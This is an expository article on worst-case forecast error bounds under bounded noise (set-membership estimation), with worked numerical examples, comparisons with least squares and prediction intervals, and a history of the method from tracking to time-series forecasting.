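# Worst-case bounds on forecast error under bounded noise

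## Forecast errors, bounded noise and random noise

Forecasting with worst-case bounds means predicting the next value of a series and giving a number that the prediction error cannot exceed if stated assumptions hold. The forecaster assumes that the noise in the data stays within known limits and that the relation behind the data is restricted, for example by a limit on how steeply it can change. The bound is calculated from these assumptions and the recorded data, and the calculation need not involve probability. Engineers developed the approach in the 1960s for tracking and control, under the names "unknown but bounded" and "set membership" estimation, and researchers in Turin applied it to time series in the 1980s.

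A series is a list of observations in order of time, for example yearly sunspot counts. To forecast the next one, the forecaster gathers some past values, and perhaps other inputs, into a vector called the regressor. Milanese and Novara, in *Set Membership prediction of nonlinear time series*, built one of their sunspot forecasts on the latest three yearly values. An unknown function f links the regressor to the next observation, and noise disturbs the result:

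y(t+1) = f(w(t)) + d(t)

Here w(t) is the regressor at time t and d(t) is the noise. At time T the forecaster knows the observations so far and the regressor w(T), and must predict the next value. Any measurement error in the regressor also contributes to the noise. An error of size δ in the regressor can shift f by at most δ times the steepest slope f can have, and Milanese and Novara add this amount to their noise bound.

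### Why data alone give no bound

Take three observations without any noise: the values 0, 1 and 2, at regressors 0, 1 and 2. The function f(w) = w fits them and gives 3 at w = 3. But so does

f(w) = w + M·w(w − 1)(w − 2)

for any number M, because the added term is zero at all three regressors. At w = 3 this function gives 3 + 6M, which can be anything at all. More data do not cure the problem. For every new regressor one multiplies in another factor, and the function still passes through all the points and still goes wherever one likes at the next one.

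Restricting the function alone does not bound the error either. Even if f is known to be constant and a hundred observations all equal 5, the constant could be 1,000 and every noise value −995. This is implausible, but nothing rules it out unless the noise is limited. Milanese and Novara therefore hold that a finite error bound requires assumptions on both the function and the noise, and Milanese and Taragna (2005) make the same point about inference on unknown systems in general.

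Forecasters usually restrict f in one of two ways. They may fix the shape of the function, such as a straight line, and leave a few coefficients unknown. Or they may leave the shape open and impose a slope limit, a maximum rate at which f can change as the regressor changes. With a slope limit of 2 and noise of at most 1, the last observation in the example above implies that f(2) is between 1 and 3, so f(3) is between −1 and 5.

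Even with both kinds of assumption, the data must be informative for the forecast error to be bounded. If f can be a line of any slope and every observation has the same regressor, the data don't limit the slope, so the error of a forecast at any other regressor has no bound. *Robust Estimation and Filtering in the Presence of Unknown but Bounded Noise* (Tempo, 1986) gives the general condition for linear problems, which is that a certain matrix built from the constraints must have full rank. Otherwise, even the best possible forecast has an infinite worst-case error.

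A worst-case bound is guaranteed only if the noise never exceeds its assumed limit and the function is nowhere steeper than the forecaster assumed. The forecaster cannot confirm these assumptions from data, although data can contradict them.

### What a noise limit leaves open

Bounded noise is an unknown disturbance that never exceeds a stated size, with no assumed probability distribution. Random noise is a random variable. The forecaster assumes a distribution for it, often a normal one, and usually also assumes that noise values at different times are independent.

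Suppose the noise must stay between −1 and +1. It might take all values in that range equally often, or it might always be +1 because someone mounted the sensor badly. It might alternate between −1 and +1, or stay at zero for years and then jump. All of these patterns satisfy the limit, and the limit alone gives no reason to think one is more likely than another.

Bounded and random noise lead to different error estimates when errors accumulate. Kreinovich, in *Interval Computations and Interval-Related Statistical Techniques*, works through the simplest case, a sum of n measurements with the same error limit. With a limit of 1, the error of the sum can reach n, since all the errors may have the same sign. If the errors are independent and uniform between −1 and +1, they partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the sum is only √(n/3). For a hundred measurements, the worst case is 100,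 while three standard deviations come to about 17. Someone who knows only the limit cannot assume this cancellation, so they must allow for the average of a hundred readings being off by a full 1, the same as a single reading. If the errors were independent and uniform, the standard deviation of that average would be about 0.06.

Engineers who know only an interval for the error commonly assume a uniform distribution over it, on the grounds that this adds the least information. Kreinovich objects that the resulting figures can badly understate the error. Measuring the distribution requires comparing the sensor with a much more accurate instrument, and sometimes none is available, as with the Hubble telescope. On the factory floor the comparison is possible but typically costs ten times as much as the sensor. Assuming a normal distribution is not safe either. Kreinovich and Shary (2016), in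 *Interval Methods for Data Fitting under Uncertainty*, report that the errors of about 40% of measuring instruments do not follow one.

Milanese and Novara describe their assumptions as somewhat weaker than the usual statistical ones. That seems right about the shape of the noise and its dependence over time, but less clearly right about its size. A normal distribution has no largest value, so a hard limit on the noise is a strong assumption that excludes values the standard statistical model permits.

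### Parameters, function values and the next observation

A forecaster may want to bound the model's coefficients (its parameters), the value of the function at the forecast point, or the next observation. It is easy to quote a bound on one of these as if it covered another.

Suppose f is a straight line, f(w) = a + bw, observed with noise of at most ±1. The observed values are 2 at w = 1 and 4 at w = 3. Then f(1) lies between 1 and 3, and f(3) lies between 3 and 5. Since two points determine a line, these two ranges determine the range of f at every other w.

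| Quantity | Smallest | Largest | Midpoint and margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope b | 0 | 2 | 1 ± 1 |
| Intercept a | −1 | 3 | 1 ± 2 |
| Function value at w = 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 ± 1 |
| Function value at w = 5 | 3 | 9 | 6 ± 3 |
| Next observation at w = 5 | 2 | 10 | 6 ± 4 |

The parameters are rather uncertain, but the function value between the two data points is known to within ±1. Farther from the data, at w = 5, it is known only to within ±3. The range for the next observation is wider still because it includes new noise, which past data cannot reveal. Even a forecaster who knew f perfectly could be wrong about that observation by up to 1.

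Papers differ in the target against which they measure forecast error. Milanese and Novara bound the error against the function's noise-free value. In Tempo's time series example, each value of the series includes its own noise term, so the target includes the fresh noise. Before comparing two published bounds, one has to check which target each one uses, because a bound on the error against the function value must be increased by the noise limit to bound the error against the observation.

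Estimating the function well everywhere is also a different problem from forecasting well at one point. Milanese and Novara had earlier found the best worst-case estimate of the whole function, but its value at the current regressor may not be the best forecast. When the current regressor contains measurement error, the true regressor could lie anywhere in a small ball around the measured one, and the midpoint of the function's possible values over that ball can differ from the midpoint at its centre. They prove that using the estimate's value as the forecast still gives a worst-case error of at most twice the smallest achievable.

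### Worst-case error, outer bounds and prediction intervals

The worst-case error of a forecast is the largest error over all functions and noise values that the assumptions and data allow. The allowed functions make up the feasible set. In the example, a forecast of 6 for the function value at w = 5 has a worst-case error of exactly 3.

A less careful calculation bounds the intercept and slope separately. The intercept lies between −1 and 3 and the slope between 0 and 2, so a + 5b lies between −1 and 13, or 6 ± 7. This range is valid but far too wide, because it allows a = 3 and b = 2 together, although that line would pass through 5 at w = 1, where the value cannot exceed 3. The number 7 is an outer bound, meaning that the error cannot exceed it if the assumptions hold, but it may be larger than the true maximum error. Here it is more than double that maximum.

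The same thing happens in less artificial calculations. In *A set-membership state estimation algorithm based on DC programming*, Alamo, Bravo and colleagues (2008) bound the function x² − exp(x) for x between 0 and 2. Its exact range is about −3.39 to −1. Basic interval arithmetic bounds x² and exp(x) separately and then subtracts, which gives −7.39 to 3 because it ignores that both terms contain the same x. Their method replaces curved pieces with straight lines that provably lie below them, and gives −4.39 to 0. Both results contain the exact range, but the second is less than half as wide as the first.

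People use outer bounds because the exact bound often takes too much computation, and an outer bound is good enough for many purposes. Kreinovich mentions nuclear engineering, where temperatures must stay below a critical value. If the outer bound on the temperature is below that value, the actual temperature is too. If the outer bound is above it, the temperature may actually reach the critical value, or the bound may just be too loose.

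A prediction interval is a range intended to contain the next observation with a stated probability, such as 95%. To compute one, the forecaster needs a distribution for the noise. In the example, the forecast of 6 is twice the second observation minus the first, so its weights (the coefficients on the past observations) are 2 and −1. If the two past noise values and the fresh one are independent and uniform between −1 and +1, the forecast misses the next observation by less than about 2.7 in 95% of cases. The 95% prediction interval therefore runs from about 3.3 to 8.7, while the guaranteed range runs from 2 to 10.

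The prediction interval is narrower than the guaranteed range because it leaves out combinations of noise values judged to be rare on the assumption that the noise is independent. If the noise instead alternates, with −1 at the first observation, +1 at the second and −1 at the third, the forecast overshoots by exactly 4, which is well outside the prediction interval and just inside the guaranteed range. If the noise follows this pattern every time, the "95%" interval misses the true value every time. But if the noise is independent and uniform, much of the guaranteed range covers cases that hardly ever occur.

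### From tracking targets to forecasting series

Kreinovich and Shary trace data fitting with bounded errors to Schweppe and to the mathematician Leonid Kantorovich, who wrote *Some new approaches to computational methods and the handling of observations* (1962). In control engineering, the first problem was to estimate the state of a moving system (hidden quantities such as its position and velocity) from imperfect measurements. The usual tool was the Kalman filter, which treats disturbances as random. Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971) credit the alternative, which treats disturbances as bounded, to Hans Witsenhausen, who wrote the MIT report *Minimax controls for uncertain systems* (1966).

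Fred Schweppe followed with *Recursive state estimation* (1968), which assumed nothing about inputs and measurement errors except limits on their magnitude or energy. The estimate is then a set of possible states instead of a single one. Since that set is usually impractical to calculate, Schweppe gave a procedure for updating an ellipsoid that always contains the true state, an outer bound in the sense above. The motivating problem was tracking an evasive target, because a pilot trying to escape does not manoeuvre at random. Later that year, Witsenhausen's *Sets of possible states of linear systems given perturbed observations* (1968) studied the set of all states compatible with the observed outputs.

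The difficulty of computing the exact set depends on the kind of limit placed on the disturbances, and Bertsekas and Rhodes compared two kinds. An energy limit caps the sum of the squared disturbances over the whole period. Under this limit, the exact set is an ellipsoid whose centre follows the same equations as the Kalman filter. An instantaneous limit caps each disturbance separately, which they considered far more natural in practice. In general, the exact set is then not an ellipsoid and cannot be described by a finite list of numbers, so they too used an ellipsoid that contains it. They left largely open how closely that ellipsoid fits the exact set.

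The same ideas spread to system identification, the branch of engineering that builds models of systems from their measured inputs and outputs. By 1991 there was enough of this work to survey. Milanese and Vicino's survey, *Optimal Estimation theory for dynamic systems with set membership uncertainty*, focuses mainly on bounds on each separate error.

Milanese, Tempo and Vicino (1984) introduced forecasting to work on bounded noise in *Robust time series prediction by optimal algorithms theory*. Their method forecasts directly from the data without first fitting a model, and they proposed it for short series and for cases where statistical assumptions look inadequate. *Optimal algorithms theory for robust estimation and prediction* (Milanese and Tempo, 1985) sets out the underlying theory. In a forecasting journal, Vicino, Tempo and colleagues (1987) tested the "optimal error predictor" on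 sunspot numbers, Canadian lynx trappings and Australian births in *Optimal error and GMDH predictors*. *Optimal error predictors for economic models* (Milanese, Tempo and Vicino, 1988) then proposed it for economic series, which often have fewer than one or two hundred observations.

In a later comparison by Milanese and Novara of sunspot forecasts for 1870 to 1892, the optimal error predictor was more accurate than a standard linear autoregression. Its root-mean-square error was 14.8 against 18.0 one year ahead, and 21.4 against 32.6 eleven years ahead. These figures cover only one series and 23 years of forecasts, and they measure typical accuracy, not how tight the guaranteed bounds were. The optimal error predictor also assumed a linear relation. Milanese and Novara replaced that assumption with a limit on the slope.

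## The set of models consistent with the data

Feasible sets are easiest to calculate for models that are linear in their parameters. Such a model has the form

f(w) = θ₁g₁(w) + θ₂g₂(w) + … + θₙgₙ(w)

The forecaster chooses the functions g₁ to gₙ but does not know the coefficients θ₁ to θₙ. The functions may be nonlinear. For example, the quadratic θ₁ + θ₂w + θ₃w² is still linear in its parameters, because each coefficient only multiplies a number the forecaster can compute from the regressor.

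### From observations to a range of forecasts

Suppose no noise value exceeds ε in size. Then a list of coefficients is compatible with the observation y(t+1) only if the model comes within ε of it:

y(t+1) − ε ≤ θ₁g₁(w(t)) + … + θₙgₙ(w(t)) ≤ y(t+1) + ε

The feasible set contains the coefficient lists that satisfy these two inequalities for every past observation. With two coefficients, each observation leaves a strip between two parallel lines, and the feasible set is the area where all the strips overlap. Taragna's *Set Membership Estimation Theory* describes the general shape as a polytope, a solid with flat faces and corners. A new observation adds another strip, which can only shrink the set or leave it unchanged.

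The function value at the current regressor w(T) is also linear in the coefficients. The forecaster minimises it subject to all the inequalities to find the lowest value consistent with the data, and maximises it under the same constraints to find the highest. Both are linear programs, meaning optimisation problems with a linear objective and linear constraints. Standard software solves them quickly, even with thousands of constraints, without having to list the corners of the set.

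Let L and U be the minimum and maximum function values that feasible coefficients can give at the forecast point. Every value between them is also possible, because any weighted average of two feasible coefficient lists satisfies the same inequalities. So if the model form and the noise limit are right, the function value is between L and U, and the next observation is between L − ε and U + ε. If no coefficients satisfy the constraints, the data contradict the assumptions. If there is no finite minimum or maximum, the data are not informative enough to bound the forecast.

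### A series of four values

Take a series in which each value is a fixed multiple of the one before, plus noise of at most 1:

y(t+1) = a·y(t) + d(t), with |d(t)| ≤ 1

The observed values are 2, 3.6, 4 and 5. There is one unknown coefficient, a, and three steps from one value to the next.

| Step | Condition | Values of a allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3.6 | 2.6 ≤ 2a ≤ 4.6 | 1.3 to 2.3 |
| 3.6 to 4 | 3 ≤ 3.6a ≤ 5 | 0.833 to 1.389 |
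| 4 to 5 | 4 ≤ 4a ≤ 6 | 1 to 1.5 |

Only values of a from 1.3 to 1.389 satisfy all three conditions. The first step sets the lower end, the second sets the upper end, and the third rules out nothing more. The current regressor is 5, so the function value 5a lies between 6.5 and 6.944, and the next observation lies between 5.5 and 7.944. These ranges hold as long as a is constant and the noise stays within ±1.

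The range for a is much narrower than any one step would give because the first two noise values were large and of opposite sign. For any feasible a, the first was at least 0.82 and the second was at most −0.68. Observations narrow the range for a more when the noise is near its limits. If all the noise values had been zero, the same three regressors would have left a uncertain by ±0.25.

### Why the midpoint is the best forecast

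The worst-case error of any forecast p of the function value is the larger of p's distances to the two ends of the range, |p − L| and |U − p|. These distances add up to at least U − L, so the larger one is at least (U − L)/2. The midpoint is (U − L)/2 from both ends, so no forecast has a smaller worst-case error.

Any other forecast in the range is at most U − L from either end, so its worst-case error is at most twice the minimum. The error equals twice the minimum only when the forecast is at an end of the range.

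In the example, the midpoint is 6.722, with a worst-case error of 0.222, and any other forecast between 6.5 and 6.944 can be wrong by at most 0.444. If the target is the next observation, the fresh noise adds 1 to both figures, making them 1.222 and 1.444. A poor choice within the range then raises the worst-case error by at most 18%, so the factor of two matters less when the fresh noise is large.

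The argument for the midpoint uses only the two ends of the range, so it does not imply that the true value is probably near the middle. If the noise were independent and uniform between its limits, all feasible values of a would have the same likelihood, and the midpoint would be one of many maximum likelihood estimates. Tempo cites a result of this kind for the general linear problem.

When the target is a list of numbers instead of one, the best estimate is the centre of the smallest ball that contains all the possible answers, and the ball's radius is the smallest achievable worst-case error. Plaskota proves this in *Noisy Information and Computational Complexity*, and also proves that any answer consistent with the data has at most twice that error, because no two points in a ball are farther apart than twice its radius. *Reduced Order Modeling and Applications to Inverse State Estimation*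 (2026) restates the underlying inequality, that the radius lies between half the diameter of the set of possible answers (the largest distance between two of its points) and the full diameter. For a single number the radius is always half the diameter, but an equilateral triangle with sides of 1 has a diameter of 1 and a radius of about 0.58.

The factor of two is useful when the centre is hard to compute but some consistent answer is easy to find. Farina, Garulli and Giannitrapani (2018), in *Distributed interpolatory algorithms for set membership estimation*, consider a network of sensors measuring the same unknown parameters. Each sensor in turn moves the current estimate to the nearest point compatible with its own measurements, then passes only this estimate to the next sensor. Farina et al. prove that the estimate converges to a point compatible with all the sensors' measurements,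 provided that the set each measurement allows is convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points) and the noise stays within its bounds. A forecast from the final point would have at most twice the smallest worst-case error, but the procedure does not calculate how large that error is.

Milanese and Novara use the same midpoint argument for functions with no parametric form, and call a forecasting method "almost optimal" if its worst-case error is always at most twice the smallest achievable.

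### Why least squares can fall outside the feasible set

Least squares chooses the a that makes the sum of squared residuals smallest, where a residual is the gap between an observation and the model's value for it. In the example,

a = (2·3.6 + 3.6·4 + 4·5) / (2² + 3.6² + 4²) = 41.6 / 32.96 ≈ 1.262

The least-squares estimate is below 1.3, so it is outside the feasible set. Its residuals are about 1.076, −0.544 and −0.049, and the first would require noise above the limit of 1. Least squares does not use this limit. It leaves the first residual at 1.076 because reducing it to 1 would increase the other two in magnitude and raise the sum of squares. Individually, the three steps give multiples of 1.8, 1.11 and 1.25, and the estimate is their average, weighted by the squared regressors. The first step gets only 12% of the weight, although it sets the lower end of the feasible range.

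The least-squares forecast is 6.311. If the assumptions hold, this is too low by at least 0.189 and perhaps by as much as 0.634, nearly three times the worst-case error of the midpoint. The factor-of-two bound does not apply to this forecast because it is outside the range. Raising a to 1.3, the nearest feasible value, gives a forecast of 6.5 and reduces the worst-case error to 0.444.

Least squares can still be appropriate under other assumptions about the noise. If the noise is assumed to be roughly normal with a standard deviation of 0.7, a residual of 1.076 is not unusual. Least squares is also the best worst-case method when the forecaster limits the sum of the squared noise values instead of each value separately. Taragna shows that the feasible set is then an ellipsoid with the least-squares estimate at its centre.

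The example shows how much the choice of limit matters. If three noise values are each at most 1 in magnitude, their squares sum to at most 3. If the forecaster keeps only this weaker condition, the feasible values of a lie in the range 1.262 ± 0.216, and the function value lies in the range 6.311 ± 1.082. This range for the function value is valid whenever the original one is, but it is almost five times as wide.

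Taragna also points out that when the sum of squares is limited, a worse fit leaves a smaller feasible set. The least-squares residuals have a sum of squares of 1.455 and the limit is 3, so other values of a can increase the sum by at most 1.545. A narrow range can therefore mean that the data nearly contradict the model, and is not by itself evidence that the model is good.

### Optimal algorithms

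Milanese, Tempo and Vicino took these ideas from a general theory of problems that cannot be solved exactly because the information is incomplete or noisy. Plaskota traces the theory to papers from the late 1940s by Kiefer, Sard and Nikolskij, and credits its first systematic treatment to Traub and Woźniakowski, who wrote *A General Theory of Optimal Algorithms* (1980). Milanese and Tempo applied the theory to parameter estimation and time series prediction when the only reliable knowledge about the errors is a bound. In their later survey, Milanese and Vicino treat regression, state estimation, prediction, interpolation and smoothing as versions of one problem, that of evaluating an unknown quantity from uncertain data.

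The theory has four ingredients: an unknown object, the quantity one wants to know about it, noisy information about it, and an algorithm, which is any rule, however complicated, that turns data into an estimate. In forecasting, the unknown object is the coefficients, the quantity is the function value at the current regressor, the information is the past observations, and the algorithm is the forecasting rule.

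A forecasting rule's local error is its worst-case error given the observations that occurred. Its global error is the largest local error over all the observations that could have occurred. Tempo calls a rule optimal if it minimises the global error, and strongly optimal, or central, if it minimises the local error for every possible set of observations. The midpoint rule is central. The smallest achievable global error is called the radius of information and depends only on the problem.

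Suppose the regressors in the example stay fixed at 2, 3.6, 4 and 5 but the outputs can vary. Plaskota proves that for linear problems of this kind the uncertainty is greatest when every output is zero. The conditions are then |2a| ≤ 1, |3.6a| ≤ 1 and |4a| ≤ 1. The last is the strictest and limits a to between −0.25 and 0.25, so the radius of information, which is the forecast's worst-case uncertainty, is 5 × 0.25 = 1.25.

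A simple rule achieves this. It ignores the first two steps, estimates a as 5/4 from the last one, and forecasts 5 × 5/4 = 6.25. If the last noise value was d, the observation was 4a + d, and the rule gives 1.25 × (4a + d) = 5a + 1.25d. Its error is 1.25d, which is at most 1.25 whatever the outputs were. Tempo proves more generally that, for a model with n coefficients, a weighted sum of at most n observations is globally optimal. The constraints that are binding in the worst case determine the weights.

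The globally optimal rule can still be a poor choice for the observations at hand, as these figures for the function value show:

| Rule | Forecast | Largest error for any outputs | Largest error given these outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of the feasible range | 6.722 | 1.25 | 0.222 |
| Last step only | 6.25 | 1.25 | 0.694 |
| Least squares | 6.311 | 1.456 | 0.634 |

The third column contains data-independent bounds, which use only the regressors and the noise limit. The fourth contains data-dependent bounds, which also use the observed outputs. In an autoregression the distinction is slightly artificial, because most of the regressors are earlier outputs, but it makes a large difference to the bounds. The last-step rule matches the midpoint rule in the third column and has about three times the midpoint rule's error in the fourth.

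The central rule takes more computation, because the forecaster has to solve two linear programs for each new set of data, while a fixed weighted sum needs only a few multiplications. Tempo attributes the linear programming solution to his earlier work with Milanese, and notes that the method allows a different noise limit for each measurement.

Taragna reports a similar gap with measurements from a position sensor. The sensor's voltage rises almost linearly with position, and the position measurements are accurate to within 0.5 mm. The data-independent bounds around the least-squares estimate put the slope between 516 and 588 volts per metre. The feasible set puts it between 541 and 558, less than a quarter of the width. For the position at which the voltage is zero, least squares gives 22.79 mm, close to the upper end of the feasible range of 22.60 to 22.81 mm. This estimate could be off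 by as much as 0.195 mm, compared with 0.106 mm for the midpoint of the range.

### Ellipsoids, boxes and zonotopes

Two linear programs give the exact range of a single forecast from a linear model. It is harder to store the feasible set itself, for example to update it as a moving system changes state. A cube in ten dimensions has 1,024 corners, and each new observation may cut some off and create others. Alamo and colleagues note that the complexity of exact polyhedra grows considerably with the number of observations and the order of the system.

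The usual solution is to store a simpler shape that contains the exact set. In ten dimensions, a box takes 20 numbers, two for each coefficient, and an ellipsoid takes 65. A zonotope is a box stretched, slanted or flattened by a linear transformation. It consists of all points p + Hz, where p is the centre, H is a matrix and each entry of z lies between −1 and 1. More columns in H allow a more complicated shape.

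All of these shapes normally include some coefficients that the data rule out, so the forecast range includes values that cannot occur. The worse the shape fits, the wider the range can become. Suppose a model has three coefficients, f(w) = θ₁w₁ + θ₂w₂ + θ₃w₃, the noise limit is 0.5, and the observed output is 0.5 at each of the regressors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1). Each coefficient must then be between 0 and 1, and so must their sum. At the regressor (2, 2, 2), the function value is twice the sum, so it lies between 0 and 2.

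The smallest box around this set allows each coefficient to be anywhere from 0 to 1 and drops the condition on the sum, so the forecast can range from 0 to 6. The centre of the box has all three coefficients at 0.5 and gives a forecast of 3, which is impossible under the assumptions. That forecast can be off by as much as 3, while the midpoint forecast of 1 can be off by at most 1. The box's centre minimises the largest possible error in any single coefficient, but it can give a bad forecast, which is a good reason to calculate the range of the forecast directly.

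Boxes remain useful for models that are nonlinear in their unknowns, where the feasible set may have curved sides or consist of separate pieces. *Estimation theory for nonlinear models and set membership uncertainty* (Milanese and Vicino, 1991) uses the smallest box that contains the feasible set, and applies it to exponential models and to autoregressive moving average (ARMA) models, in which past noise values also have unknown coefficients.

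An ellipsoid fits slanted sets better than a box does, but it fits corners badly. If the exact set is a cube, the smallest ellipsoid around it is the ball through its corners. In n dimensions that ball extends √n times as far along each axis as the cube does, so with ten coefficients some forecast ranges are more than three times too wide. A zonotope can have both slanted sides and corners. In the earlier example of a straight line through two observations, the feasible set is a parallelogram. This is a zonotope, and it gives the exact range of 6 ± 3, where the box gave 6 ± 7. But zonotopes are symmetric about their centre, so none can exactly match the feasible set in the three-coefficient example, which is a pyramid.

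When the forecaster updates the set repeatedly, the looseness can accumulate. Alamo and colleagues first find a zonotope that contains every state the system could have moved to, then bound the states that the new measurement allows, and then enclose the overlap in another zonotope. The next step starts from that zonotope, including any impossible states it contains. The result is still an outer bound if the assumed limits hold, but it can be very loose. Even in this simplified procedure, the number of corners to check doubles with each additional state variable, and they consider the computation practical for systems of low order.

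A feasible set can also be too small. Tempo warns that when the model is only a good approximation of the real system, a long record can shrink the set until it understates the true uncertainty. He proposes letting the noise limit grow exponentially with the age of the observation, so that older data constrain the set less and less. In the four-value example, if the limit is 1 for the latest step, 1.2 for the one before and 1.44 for the first, the feasible values of a run from 1.08 to 1.444, and the function value from 5.4 to 7.22. This range is about four times as wide as the original, which depended heavily on holding the oldest observation to the same noise limit as the latest.

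### The 1987 forecasting study

In the *International Journal of Forecasting*, Vicino and colleagues compared forecasts based on this theory with those of standard statistical models. Their optimal error predictor treats the series as a sum of known functions with unknown coefficients, plus bounded noise. They also tested the Group Method of Data Handling (GMDH), a technique for building nonlinear models. It appears in later comparisons as a polynomial model.

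The sunspot and lynx series are standard tests, while the series of Australian births had only recently appeared. Tempo lists the competing models, which included autoregressive, ARMA and ARIMA models (the last work with the changes in a series), mixed harmonic models, and bilinear models, which contain products of past values and past noise. "Subset" versions of the autoregressive and bilinear models, which leave out some terms, also competed.

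The optimal error predictor and GMDH were both accurate one step ahead compared with some of the linear and nonlinear statistical models. Later results for sunspots from 1870 to 1892 support this for GMDH. In *SM Nonlinear time series prediction*, Milanese reports that GMDH had a root-mean-square error of 14.7 one year ahead, against 16.6 for the bilinear model, and 29.4 eleven years ahead, against 32.6. Vicino and colleagues report very good results for the optimal error predictor in forecasts several steps ahead.

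These results are good evidence that the optimal error predictor forecasts well on a few short annual series, but weak evidence that its error bounds are right, because a midpoint forecast can be accurate even if the noise limit is wrong. The bounds are far more sensitive to the noise limit than the forecast is. In the four-value example, lowering the limit from 1 to 0.9 changes the forecast by less than 1%, from 6.722 to 6.778, but cuts the worst-case error to one eighth, from 0.222 to 0.028. With a limit of 0.88, no value of the parameter a fits the data.

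## Bounds from a limit on how fast the function can change

The linear programs above require the forecaster to choose a formula for f, and if the formula is wrong, the calculated range can miss the true value even when the noise limit is right. Milanese and Novara assume no formula and limit only how fast f can change, because searching through candidate formulas takes time and yields only an approximation, whose effect on forecast errors is very hard to assess. The slope limit is still an assumption. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) notes that nobody can estimate an upper bound on the slope without sampling every possible input.

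### The upper and lower envelopes

Let yᵢ be the observation that followed a past regressor wᵢ. Let ε be the noise limit, γ the slope limit, and ‖w − wᵢ‖ the straight-line distance between w and wᵢ. The noise limit puts f(wᵢ) between yᵢ − ε and yᵢ + ε. Between wᵢ and another regressor w, f can rise or fall by at most γ times the distance. So

yᵢ − ε − γ‖w − wᵢ‖ ≤ f(w) ≤ yᵢ + ε + γ‖w − wᵢ‖

This holds for every past observation, so f(w) cannot exceed the smallest of the upper limits or fall below the largest of the lower ones. As w varies, these two values trace out an upper envelope U and a lower envelope L:

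U(w) = minimum over i of (yᵢ + ε + γ‖w − wᵢ‖)

L(w) = maximum over i of (yᵢ − ε − γ‖w − wᵢ‖)

Milanese and Novara (2004), in *Set Membership identification of nonlinear systems*, prove that these are the tightest possible bounds. The reason is that U and L themselves satisfy the assumptions. Each expression inside the minimum changes by at most γ per unit of distance, so U does too. At a past regressor wⱼ, U is at most yⱼ + ε, because yⱼ is one of the observations in the minimum. U is also at least yⱼ − ε there, provided that every pair of observations satisfies

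|yᵢ − yⱼ| ≤ 2ε + γ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖

If some pair violates this condition, no function within the assumed limits can fit both observations, so the limits are wrong. If all pairs satisfy it, either U or L could be the true function. Any smaller upper bound would exclude a function that fits everything the forecaster knows. Milanese and Novara require f to be smooth, and U has kinks, but they show that smooth functions satisfying the assumptions come arbitrarily close to U.

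As before, the midpoint of the range is the best forecast, and its worst-case error is half the width, (U − L)/2. The 2004 paper proves that the midpoints across all regressors also form the best worst-case estimate of the whole function. Milanese and Novara (2011), in *Unified Set Membership theory for identification, prediction and filtering of nonlinear systems*, treated function estimation, forecasting and filtering as instances of a single theory.

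### Two observations

Suppose there is one input, x, and the observations are 1 at x = 0 and 2 at x = 2. The slope limit is 1 and the noise limit is 0.2. At x = 1, the first observation limits the function's value to 1 ± 1.2, or −0.2 to 2.2. The second limits it to 2 ± 1.2, or 0.8 to 3.2. Both must hold, so the value lies between 0.8 and 2.2, an interval with midpoint 1.5 and half-width 0.7. A new observation at x = 1 would include fresh noise, so it could lie anywhere from 0.6 to 2.4.

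| x | Lowest value of f | Highest value of f | Midpoint | Half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

Near each observation, the forecast equals the observed value. Between x = 0.5 and x = 1.5, it rises from 1 to 2 at the maximum slope. Beyond x = 2, it stays at 2 because the method does not extend trends. The half-width there grows by 1 for each further unit of x.

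The half-width is at most ε plus γ times the distance to the nearest past regressor. This bound is data-independent and equals 1.2 at x = 1. The data-dependent half-width there is only 0.7 because the function must rise from about 1 to about 2, which uses part of the change that the slope limit allows.

The bound depends heavily on the slope limit. Raising the limit from 1 to 2 leaves the forecast at x = 1 unchanged but increases the half-width from 0.7 to 1.7. Lowering it to 0.3 leaves 1.5 as the only possible value, and below 0.3 the two observations contradict the assumptions. With the limit at 0.3, a rule that repeats the nearest observation would be wrong by exactly 0.5 at x = 1, while the midpoint would have no error. Yet the rule's error also never exceeds the data-independent bound. Milanese and Novara note that a rule that is optimal over all possible data can be worse than the midpoint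 by an arbitrarily large factor on the data actually observed.

A noise limit that is the same for every observation has no effect on the forecast. It raises U and lowers L by the same amount, so it cancels when the forecaster averages them. The forecast at x = 1 would be 1.5 whether the noise limit were 0.2 or 20.

### Errors in the current regressor

Errors of up to δ in the past regressors raise the noise limit from ε to ε + γδ. If the current regressor may also be off by δ, the error of the midpoint forecast is at most

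(U − L)/2 + γδ

with U and L evaluated at the measured regressor.

The midpoint may no longer be the best forecast when the regressor is measured with error. Suppose three exact observations are −1, 0 and −1, at x = −1, 0 and 1, and the slope limit is 1. The function must then rise with slope 1 until x = 0 and fall with slope −1 from there to x = 1. If the measured regressor is 0 and δ is 1, the true regressor lies between −1 and 1, so the function value lies between −1 and 0. The best forecast is −0.5, with a worst-case error of 0.5. The midpoint at the measured regressor is 0, which could be wrong by 1.

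The factor of two holds for any forecast within the range of values the function could take, so it also holds for the midpoint, which is always in that range.

The midpoint is exactly optimal when one past observation sets the upper envelope everywhere within δ of the measured regressor and one, possibly the same one, sets the lower envelope there. The highest possible value is then exactly γδ above U and the lowest is γδ below L, so the range stays symmetric about the midpoint. This happens in the two-observation example if the current regressor is 1 ± 0.2 and the past regressors are exact. The first observation sets the upper envelope and the second sets the lower envelope throughout that interval, so the range widens from 0.8–2.2 to 0.6–2.4 and 1.5 is still the best forecast.

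Milanese and Novara also give a refined forecast for other cases. They divide the space of regressors into cells according to which observation sets the upper envelope, and do the same for the lower envelope. With two inputs, the borders between cells are pieces of hyperbolas. The envelopes can peak or dip at the corners of these cells, so they check the corners within δ of the measured regressor and shift the midpoint accordingly. The refined forecast is still only guaranteed to be within a factor of two of optimal, but the method also gives lower and upper limits on its worst-case error. If these limits coincide, the forecast is optimal. Finding the corners takes extra computation.

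### Local slope limits

A single slope limit has to cover the steepest part of the function. *Functions with average smoothness* (2020) notes that one pair of points can make this limit arbitrarily large even if the function is nearly constant everywhere else. Novara, in *Set Membership identification of nonlinear models*, writes that the envelopes may be far apart when data are scarce.

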